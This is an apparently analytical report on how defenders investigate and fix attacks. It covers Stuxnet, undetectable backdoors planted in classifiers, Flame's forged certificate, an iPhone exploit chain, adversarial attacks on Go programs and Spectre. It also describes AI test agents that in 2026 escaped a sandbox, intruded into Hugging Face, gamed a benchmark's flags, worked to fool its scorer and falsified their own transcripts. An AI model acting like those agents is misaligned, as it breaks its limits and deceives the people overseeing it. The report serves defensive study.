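About five months later, a different symptom led to the discovery. Computers belonging to a customer in Iran kept crashing and restarting, and the problem reached Sergey Ulasen at VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus. Ulasen recalled in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*, an interview with Kaspersky (2011), that he first suspected a Windows misconfiguration or a conflict between programs. Both explanations became unlikely when he learned that freshly installed machines had the same problem. The usual detection tools had found nothing. He and his colleagues found the malware only after gaining remote access to an infected computer. It used several zero-days and carried stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software.

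Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* concludes that Stuxnet had existed for at least a year before its discovery, and the VirusTotal sample extends that to about three years. The attackers had made the later version easier to find by adding the Windows exploits that helped it spread. That version also still contained the code for the pressure attack but no longer ran it. Langner thinks people might never have found the stealthier earlier version without the later one.

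At Natanz, the broken centrifuges were visible long before anyone recognized an attack. Defenders who see only damage need to rule out accidents, as Ulasen could with the fresh installations. They also need measurements that the attacker does not control. Inspectors had one in their count of broken machines, but it could show damage only after it happened. If the attacker is an AI model, its developers might also try to use interpretability to find information inside the model about readings it has falsified.

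### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better programmer might have avoided both the XZ delay and the Stuxnet crashes. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can tamper with some trained classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) without leaving anything a test could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for approving loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

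The bank wants a test that distinguishes a backdoored classifier from one trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if every efficient test fails. Let h be an honestly trained classifier, h̃ a backdoored one, and A any test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Undetectability means that

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the strength of the cryptography. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n. The bank could still run the test, but the result would tell it almost nothing.

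The claim's strength depends on what the bank can examine. In the weaker version, the bank can submit applications and read the decisions but cannot look inside the classifier. In the stronger version, it also has the classifier's weights, the numbers set during training.

The construction for the weaker version works on any classifier and uses a digital signature. The company creates a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check a signature. It then adds a signature check alongside the original classifier. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is invalid, as it almost always will be, the original classifier decides. If it is valid, the added part gives whatever answer the company wants. To use the backdoor, the company signs the message and writes the signature into the application's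 less important digits.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the two classifiers treat differently. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Collecting many signed applications would not help the bank, because they do not enable anyone to sign a new one.

Someone with access to the weights, however, may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and do not try to disguise the added check. Even if the bank detected the backdoor, it could not produce an input that triggers it.

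The XZ backdoor used the same idea. According to a preliminary analysis by Filippo Valsorda, reposted by Patrakov (2024), the backdoor ran a command only if it came with a valid signature under a fixed public key. The signature also covered the server's identifying key, so nobody could record a command sent to one server and reuse it on another. A later analysis by Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, describes how the code extracts that public key from itself. Testers who sent ordinary login attempts and looked only at the replies would have had no realistic chance of triggering the backdoor. Freund noticed it anyway because he was measuring processor time, which is not part of the output. That might not work on a neural network, because for some signature schemes the check fits in four layers and adds no depth to a network that already has at least that many.

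Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger version only for particular simple networks. In their main example, the company draws the first layer of weights at random, passes the results through cosine functions and trains only the final layer. A dishonest company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers, so that the weights look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips its sign and so reverses the decision. No efficient test can detect the pattern, even with all the weights and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe.

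Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The company adds the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains one input both with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it themselves. The paper left open whether an attacker can make a backdoor that is both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy. It also didn't settle whether the hidden pattern would survive further training of the random layer, which is normal for modern networks.

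Within its assumptions, the theorem applies to every efficient test, including any that a superintelligent defender could devise. But it only covers tests run before the defender has seen the backdoor used. Once the company starts selling approvals, some of those borrowers may fail to repay, and the bank will see the losses. It may also find two nearly identical applications with opposite decisions. As at Natanz, though, a few extra losses could pass for ordinary bad loans. The theorem also doesn't rule out a repair that removes the backdoor without finding it.

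Seeing a backdoor in use can also reveal more than the theorem might suggest. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples, so the model has to learn from those labels which inputs count as triggers. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. In tests on four language models, a simple secret rule became easier for the defender to reconstruct as the attack became more reliable. When the rule was cryptographically hard, the attacker could not install the backdoor. This result does not cover Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, because their attacker changes the model directly or tampers with the random numbers.

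Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender must already have a representative set of triggering inputs, and access to the weights does not provide one. In practice, these inputs come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from analysis after an incident, and an attacker who rarely uses the trigger will leave few to collect.

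## Working out an unknown attack from its traces

Someone trying to anticipate attacks has to search through everything an attacker might do, while an investigator only has to explain one attack that already worked. Suppose a system has 1,000 components and an exploit depends on an unexpected combination of three of them. Before the attack, a defender would have about 166 million combinations to consider. If records show that the attacker touched only 20 components, 1,140 combinations remain. If the investigator can also rerun the exploit on a copy of the system, she may need only 20 trials, disabling a different component in each. The exploit fails only when she disables a component it needs.

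Real investigations are harder than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that the records are complete and that the investigator will understand the combination once she finds it. Outsiders could read the complete DES tables, for example, without knowing what they were for. Some exploits are also hard to rerun, like the XZ backdoor, which only its owner could trigger.

### One forged certificate

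Flame was espionage software that recorded keystrokes, Skype conversations and sound from the microphone, mostly on computers in Iran. Iran's computer emergency team, Kaspersky and the Hungarian research group CrySyS Lab discovered it in May 2012. It had been active since at least 2010, and possibly since 2007. It spread through local networks by posing as Windows Update and offering other computers a false update with a valid Microsoft signature.

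Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, describe how the attackers got that signature. Someone who signs a file digitally signs a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. The hash function in this case was MD5, which turns an input of any length into 128 bits. If two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on either is valid for both. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint. They tricked a Microsoft licensing service into signing the one that looked harmless, then copied the signature onto the other, which could sign Windows software.

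To make the fingerprints match, they used a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks two different beginnings of equal length, P and P′, and searches for short blocks C and C′ such that

MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S)

for any shared ending S, where ‖ means joining pieces end to end. The beginnings can hold whatever the attacker wants the two certificates to say, and the blocks look like random data.

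Academic researchers already knew this was possible. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented the first MD5 collisions in 2004, although the two files in each collision could differ only in the random-looking blocks. Later work removed that restriction, and in 2009 a team including Marc Stevens presented a forged certificate that would have let its holder vouch for false websites. Microsoft had been moving its new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008, but it overlooked the licensing service.

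On 3 June 2012, days after Flame's discovery became public, Microsoft announced that attackers had exploited "an older cryptography algorithm" and revoked the certificates involved. It could do this without knowing how they had produced the collision used to forge a certificate. Stevens, a cryptanalyst at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, examined the forged certificate that same month. He first assumed that Flame's makers had used his own published method, but CWI (2012) announced that they had used a variant that was new to him.

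Stevens had only the forged certificate, because nobody has found the harmless one that Microsoft signed. He could still recover part of the missing certificate because of how MD5 works. MD5 reads a file in blocks of 512 bits and updates a 128-bit internal state after each one. A collision attack tracks the difference between the states of two files and chooses blocks that reduce it to zero. The known attacks use only a few patterns of difference between paired blocks. Stevens's software takes a block from the file it has, applies one of those patterns to guess the missing partner, and checks whether the two computations reach the same state. An ordinary file would almost never pass this check, so a match exposes the forgery and recovers the missing block.

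In this way Stevens recovered four pairs of blocks, which he analysed in a 2013 paper. The differences within each pair did not fit any published chosen-prefix attack and were closer to Wang's earlier work. Fillinger and Stevens then reconstructed much of the method from those four pairs. Flame's makers had used the first two pairs together to remove one part of the difference, letting the rest change mostly at random, and the last two to remove whatever was left. In 2013 Stevens had assumed that each block was meant to remove a particular difference, so his estimates of how much computation the attack needed were wrong.

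The reconstruction that best fits the evidence requires about 2^49.3 runs of MD5's basic step, or roughly 40,000 hours on one processor core. The best published attack needed about 2^44.55 runs, some 27 times fewer. Even the lowest figure that Fillinger and Stevens could prove for Flame's method, 2^46.6, is about four times the published one. They concluded that the attack took considerable expertise but showed no sign of superior techniques.

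Flame's makers therefore had a new method but not a better one, and they were about as skilled as the academics who investigated them. They also had little reason to hide their method, since nobody had yet published a way to recover a collision from one of its two files. A more careful attacker might have left fewer traces. Some questions about Flame remain open, including how its makers searched for their blocks. Fillinger (2013), in *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware*, rejected Stevens's explanation for one detail and proposed another, but could not test it conclusively with only one sample.

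Stevens recognized an unpublished attack within weeks, while the cryptographers who studied DES took fifteen years. He could work from a successful forgery, whereas they had only a set of suspicious-looking tables. He had also helped develop a similar attack, so he knew what kind to look for. I suspect this earlier work mattered more than having the forgery, because without it the forged certificate would have looked to him like a valid one with some random data in it.

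### An undocumented feature in the iPhone

Kaspersky's investigators had less evidence to work with in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the company disclosed in June 2023. The targets included Kaspersky employees, and staff first noticed odd traffic from iPhones on the office wireless network. Apple does not let owners look closely at a running iPhone, so the investigators examined backups and found traces of infection going back to 2019. The attack arrived in an invisible message and required no action from the phone's owner.

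The malware deleted the attachment that had carried the exploit. But it did not survive a restart, so the attackers had to reinfect the phones. Kaspersky's team placed its own equipment between the phones and the internet and captured the stages of the attack as they arrived. By December 2023 Boris Larin and his colleagues could describe the full chain, which used four zero-days.

Most of the chain relied on familiar kinds of software faults, but one step used a hardware feature of Apple's chips that no public document described and Apple's own software did not use. By writing data to certain addresses with a matching check value, the attackers could change memory that the chip was supposed to protect even from someone who controlled the operating system. Larin's team learned how to operate the feature by studying the attackers' code, but never found out how the attackers knew about it.

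Kaspersky's team had all the evidence but also seems to have misread part of it at first, taking the check value for a custom security measure. After the team published its findings, Hector Martin, an outside engineer who had been adapting Linux to Apple's chips and knew the hardware better, recognized the value as an error-correcting code, which hardware uses to catch memory faults. This suggested that the feature gave direct access to the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

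Apple didn't need this explanation to respond. In July 2023 it released an update that stopped software from reaching the addresses. The feature is still in the chips, so under the narrower definition the update was a mitigation. Apple needed to know which addresses the attackers used to write the update, and the exploit had to contain those addresses to work.

### Seventeen thousand actions

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software faults. It had disabled some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to confine the agents to a sandbox, a closed environment without open internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the intrusion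 to a research model it had trained to be highly persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers.

The agents got out through a zero-day in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. They then uploaded a dataset that made the machine processing it reveal its files, and soon found a way to run commands on that machine. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on a single machine to administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

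Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the first signal to a language model that separates real threats from routine noise in the company's security alerts. A combination of alerts revealed the attack, but the warning could have come sooner. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the company's later account, the system did not raise the severity of the alerts as it should have, so they were not pieced together while the attack was running. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

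While expelling the agents, the investigators retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. According to the company's description, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company matched these logs against its own and recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. An analyst who spent two minutes on each would have needed about 73 eight-hour days. The agents had also encrypted many of their commands and split them into pieces.

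Hugging Face first tried leading commercial AI models, but the analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the company's later timeline names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. With it, the investigators deciphered most of the hidden commands, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Using GLM-5.2 also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's own systems.

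The attacker's models had reduced safeguards, while the defender's first choice of models refused to help. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before they need it. It does not treat this difference as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Some of the evidence also survived in Hugging Face's public repositories, where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, outside analysts report that they retrieved 510 of the 544 items in two of these repositories. The items cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108, but for that period the analysts could follow part of the operation command by command.

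The case is weaker evidence on whether defenders can understand an unfamiliar kind of attack. *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, an analysis by the security company Akamai, argues that every step relied on techniques that professional testers would have found unremarkable in 2015. Several of the faults were new, including more than one in Artifactory, but JFrog, which makes Artifactory, could reproduce the Artifactory faults working with OpenAI and confirm that its patches worked. A capable human could have found faults like these, but no human team could easily have matched the number of agents trying things at once. The intrusion therefore mainly tested how quickly defenders could process a very large amount of evidence.

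### Identifying the attacker

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model it was or whose. OpenAI had already seen several warning signs. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

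On 4 July the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable. The next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took it offline, and over two days OpenAI withdrew the shared password the agents had been using and blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave each other messages and had reached the public internet.

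OpenAI's staff had understood each event well enough to connect it with a test, but they missed what the events meant together. OpenAI says its leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were. In terms of the loop, the staff had noticed the behavior and partly explained it, but they treated it as a fault in one server.

On 19 July another alert flagged agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. Nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its attacker took them. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*,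 Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail, because OpenAI learned of its own role by reporting credentials that had already been revoked.

Seven days had passed since the end of the intrusion, and four since Hugging Face announced it. During that week Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop them from running. On 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI shut down the tests on 20 July and later paused other work. Hugging Face had reconstructed most of the agents' actions in hours, but connecting the two companies' evidence took longer.

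### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they had come to steal the answers to their test. The inference was reasonable, because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. But an outside investigation with access to the agents' reasoning reached a different conclusion.

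For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. Around 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

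Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known fault. The agent has to exploit the fault and return a flag, a piece of hidden data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because nobody could exploit the fault. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of starting the board, they worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could calculate the answers.

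The agents had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't think submitting their calculated flags would be enough. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could probably have passed by submitting those flags. Instead, the agents organized large projects to fool the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and Wijk and colleagues judge that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked.

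The actions that Hugging Face recovered fit either motive, because an agent looking for answers would search many of the same files as an agent looking for clues about the scorer. Investigators could close the routes into Hugging Face without knowing the motive, but anyone predicting what the agents would do next would need to know it. Agents that want answers may stop once they have them, but these agents already had their flags and kept going.

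The transcripts were not perfectly reliable either. The agents expected the scorer to read the transcripts, so they studied ways to falsify, edit or delete them. They developed a technique that made a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. Wijk and colleagues found some successful falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though all that they saw was small in scale. The investigators benefited because few agents had tried to deceive anyone other than the scorer.

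Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than three people could read, so they used roughly $400,000 of AI computing credits and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their records did not include everything the agents under investigation had done. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although they state that it made no important redactions beyond those they point out. I find their account of the motive more convincing than Hugging Face's because they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. But their account still depends on whatever reasoning the agents wrote down, in records that some of them had learned to alter.

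### When traces are enough

In all three cases, investigators had traces that the attackers had failed to remove or could not avoid leaving. Flame had to present its forged certificate to every computer it tried to infect, or the computer would have rejected the false update. The iPhone attackers had to deliver their exploit to the phone, where someone watching the connection could record it. Such evidence is much harder to hide than a log. Having the logs from the Hugging Face intrusion depended more on luck, since the agents could have deleted many of them and stored fewer of their files in public. Defenders can make their records more likely to survive by keeping copies where an intruder cannot change them.

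Traces helped only when somebody knew enough to interpret them. Stevens had studied attacks on MD5 for years, and Martin knew Apple's hardware. Hugging Face's investigators faced familiar techniques in unusual numbers, so a language model could help them sort through the evidence. If an attack relied on unknown facts about physics or the human mind, there might be no specialist to ask and nothing similar in an AI assistant's training data. Even with a complete log of what the attacker did, defenders might not be able to work out why the attack succeeded.

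They also needed time. Fillinger and Stevens published their reconstruction three years after Microsoft had revoked the certificates, and Kaspersky took about six months to publish the full iPhone chain. In both cases, a partial explanation had been enough to block the attack, so the full one could wait. Hugging Face reconstructed its attack much faster, but its attacker, like the others, had not destroyed the defender's systems or locked out its staff. If an attacker did either in its first attempt, there might be nobody able to use the evidence, however good it was.

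These cases probably make reconstruction look easier than it usually is, because investigators publish their successes more often than their failures. Researchers eventually re-examined the early Stuxnet sample, but we don't know how many other samples nobody has returned to. None of the three attackers was clearly more skilled than human experts, so we cannot infer from these cases how often people would succeed against one that was.

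Of the three conditions, expert knowledge is the hardest to arrange after an attack has begun. A company can install better logging in advance and keep backups to buy time, but nobody can train a specialist in a field that does not exist yet. Defenders facing an attack from such a field would have to discover some of what the attacker knew, using the attack as their main evidence. Flame and the iPhone chain suggest that defenders may be able to block the attack long before they finish working this out.

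## Why an understood exploit can survive its patch

Fully explaining an attack is only the second step of the loop. Investigators still have to remove the root cause, and some well-understood exploits have kept coming back after repairs that seemed to work. The clearest experiments come from the board game Go, where attackers that play badly beat a superhuman AI program by a method a person can explain to a novice.

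### Two tricks against the same program

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row.

KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. For each position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then plays out the promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for recent versions to play at a superhuman level.

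*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained to beat KataGo. Each attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could submit any position to its network to see how it would respond. The attackers never became good players, and amateurs beat them easily.

The first attacker exploited passing. It secured one corner and left some of its stones inside the area KataGo controlled. Human players would usually agree that such stones were lost and remove them, but under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker passed in reply and won on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's network playing without search, and its training took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

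Wang and colleagues fixed the early passing by hand, adding a rule that KataGo may pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside its own secure territory. The patched program cannot lose by passing early, and it plays about as well as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used search. The network may still evaluate passing as badly as it did before, but the rule overrides it in every position, including those nobody has tried.

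A new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a loop of stones. KataGo then fails to protect the loop, and the attacker captures all of it, which usually decides the game. This "cyclic" attacker won 95.7 percent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72 percent at ten million visits.

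Human experts have since used the trick without computer help to beat several superhuman programs. A novice who knows about it can avoid it.

### Training on the trap

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to remove the cyclic weakness by training. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and since December 2022 a small share of these games has started from positions that contain the trap. The share began at 0.08 percent and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions. The retrained networks defended well against the original attacker.

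To test whether KataGo could withstand new attacks, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained attackers against its strongest network from the end of 2023. A retrained cyclic attacker won 65 percent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell with more search, but it still won 27 percent at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

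Another attacker, called the "gift" attacker, exploits a weakness unrelated to loops. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo would need to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, and the exchange revives a group of the attacker's stones that was effectively dead. The attacker was trained with 6 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

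The gift is a strange mistake. KataGo had trained under the repetition rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids, yet it still played as if the rule did not matter. The exchange would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attackers to the training. By May the newest network had received more than twice as much of this special training as the version from a year earlier. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker that used a larger, more elongated loop and won 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

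### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also automated the cycle of attack and repair. They began with the KataGo network from before the special training and with the original cyclic attacker. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. KataGo played about 18 percent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

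At 256 visits, each repaired version soon won more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it had just trained on. With a little search, it also usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A defender who tested the repair only against known attacks would have thought it nearly complete, just as they would have with the faulty patch that capped the name field at 20 characters.

After the ninth repair, one more round of training produced an attacker that won 42 percent of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Training this attacker took 26 percent of the computation used to train the defended KataGo. A second attacker, trained without access to the versions from the intermediate rounds, took less than 5 percent. It won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

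Both attacks still used loops. The loops differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them, but this hardly changes how hard the attack is for a person to answer. KataGo had learned to handle particular versions of the attack, and its skill carried over poorly to others.

The computation figures compare the attacker's training with all of KataGo's training, including the years before anyone tried to defend it. But within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so each repair took comparatively little. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo secure. Their repairs also increased the computation needed for a successful attack, especially against a KataGo that searched deeply.

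The experiments favoured the attacker, which always had the last turn and could practise without limit against a frozen copy of its victim. An attacker who could not obtain a copy would have to practise on the real system, where the defender might notice and change the defence again. But anyone who releases a model for download lets attackers practise on a copy without limit, as Tseng and colleagues did.

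### A suspected root cause

Someone can know how the trick works on the board without knowing why KataGo falls for it. Wu had suggested that the type of network might be a root cause. KataGo and probably all the other programs that shared the weakness used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information mostly from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn to use local clues to judge whether a group is safe, and those clues would mislead it about a large loop.

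If this explanation is right, a different type of network should remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which loses to human amateurs and had never trained against this program, still won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

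Convolution therefore cannot be the whole cause. A much deeper transformer might still do better, and Tseng and colleagues cite other researchers whose combination of convolution and a transformer resisted cyclic positions better but was not immune. The other possible causes are broader. A program that practises only against itself may never have its mistakes exploited, because its opponent shares them, or the problem may lie in how neural networks learn in general. Measuring KataGo's internal activity is another way to look for the cause.

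David Wu said in an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still called the underlying research problem "unsolved".

### Rules and examples

The passing exploit was easy to repair because programmers could write the correction as an exact rule and enforce it outside the network. The loop exploit is harder to repair this way. A programmer could easily write code that detects a loop, but KataGo also has to evaluate whether the loop is in danger, which depends on which side can capture the other first.

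Wu described how complicated these races can become. The outcome depends on how many empty points each group has left, whether the groups share them, the size of any enclosed spaces, and fights in which players repeatedly recapture a single stone. Three or four groups may be involved at once. A hand-written rule covering all this would be a large part of a Go program, and people turned to neural networks because they could not write a good enough Go program by hand.

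The correction therefore has to go through the network, which Wu can't edit as he would a line of code. He can only supply positions and results and let training adjust the network. The network may learn the right rule, or it may learn a substitute that gives the same answers on most of the examples.

His explanation of the mistake shows how a substitute can go wrong. In Go, a group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, cannot be captured. Some apparent eyes are false because the opponent can eventually force the player to fill them. A shortcut for an eye away from the edge is to call it false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This usually works, but in a loop two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. People make this mistake at first too, but once someone explains the exception, they can usually apply it to loops of any shape,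 whereas networks seem to need examples of many separate arrangements.

Suppose KataGo's judgement of a loop depends on ten features of the position, each with five possible values. That gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, arrangements. If the network learns to judge 99.9 percent of them correctly, it will still misjudge almost 9,800. An ordinary opponent might never reach one of these, but an attacker that can practise against the network needs to find only one that it can reliably steer the game into.

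A defender can therefore understand an exploit perfectly and still have no way to put that understanding into the system that needs it. Unlike code, which can hold an exact rule, a trained network can only be pushed towards one, and the defender then has to find out how closely the network follows it.

This may be less of a problem for language models, because developers can state a new rule in words. But training also determined how a model responds to written instructions, so it may follow the rule in familiar cases and fail in unusual ones. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should have been an easier setting for securing an AI system. The attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and KataGo plays far better than any human. If training cannot reliably remove one well-described weakness there, developers have little reason to assume that retraining a general-purpose AI after an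 incident will remove the cause.

### Old flaws in new exploits

Programmers can edit the faulty rule in ordinary software, yet attackers often exploit almost the same flaw again. Google's Project Zero team keeps a public list of zero-days that attackers have used. In June 2022, team member Maddie Stone counted 18 so far that year and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that software makers had already patched. For all of 2022, Google counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or about 41 percent.

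These shares cover only detected attacks. Defenders who already know a flaw may be better at recognizing its variants, so the share of variants among all zero-days could be lower. The counts still show that studying old patches is a productive way to find new exploits.

Some of the patches blocked one route and left the root cause in place. For a flaw in Windows and another in Chrome, developers closed the path that the sample exploit took through the program, but attackers later reached the same underlying fault by a different path. A programmer could have avoided this by tracing the fault further, as Mozilla did when it froze the shared templates in Firefox instead of fixing each escape separately.

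Later code changes can also undo a good patch. Engineers working on WebKit, the software that displays pages in Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 but accidentally reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganizing the code. By early 2022, attackers were exploiting it. The engineers who made the original repair had evidently understood the flaw well enough to remove it, but that did not prevent its return. Developers can reduce this risk with a permanent automated test that fails if the flaw comes back.

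### Spectre and the price of a real fix

Spectre is a family of processor flaws that researchers made public in January 2018. Its root cause is a technique that makes modern processors fast. When a program reaches a decision that depends on data still arriving from memory, the processor predicts the outcome from past behaviour and starts work on the instructions that would follow. This saves time if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

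After the processor discards the results of a wrong guess, the data it fetched stays for a while in its cache, which software can read faster than main memory. An attacker can cause a wrong guess that makes the processor use a secret, such as part of a password, and fetch different data depending on the secret's value. By timing later memory accesses, the attacker can work out which data was fetched and infer the secret. This can work even if the program's own safety check is correct, because the processor ran ahead before the check finished.

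Specialists understood this from the start, and they knew that stopping processors from guessing would remove the cause but make the processors much slower. Chip makers and software developers instead restricted particular kinds of guess or kept one program from influencing the guesses made for another. In this report's terms, these are mostly mitigations, and researchers have kept finding ways around them.

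One widely used mitigation, retpoline, replaced a dangerous kind of jump between instructions with a "return", the instruction a program uses to go back to where it was. Developers considered returns much safer. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich published Retbleed, which showed that attackers could also make some AMD and Intel processors mispredict returns.

Intel had also added a protection to its newer chips that labels each learned guess with the privilege level of the program that produced it. In May 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that these labels could be wrong. The processor records what it has learned slightly late, so if it switches from an ordinary program to the operating system at the wrong moment, it can label the ordinary program's guess with the operating system's privilege level. That same month, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed that attacks could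 work even when guesses were kept separate by privilege level, because an attacker could get privileged code to train the processor into harmful guesses about that same code. In September the Zurich group described another variant, which let a customer's virtual machine on a shared server extract secrets from the software that hosted it.

Chip makers could respond to each discovery because researchers explained it to them before publishing. But each response addressed a particular way of misusing the guesses, and the chips kept guessing. Unlike Wu with KataGo, the chip makers know of a change that would remove the root cause, but they have judged its drawbacks too great.

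That judgement has been reasonable so far, because Spectre attacks are difficult to carry out and criminals usually have easier ways to steal a password. But it depends on new variants remaining rare and hard to use. If an AI system could find and exploit them as easily as it finds ordinary software faults, the owners of shared servers would have to either run them much more slowly or patch one variant after another.

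## Repairing what is not understood

Chip makers could stop every Spectre attack, including undiscovered ones, by building processors that never run instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. They would have to understand only that all Spectre attacks rely on this speculative execution. Defenders who cannot explain an exploit can sometimes do something similar by removing or changing a part of the system large enough to contain the fault, though they usually have to give up more when they know less about it.

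### Switching the function off

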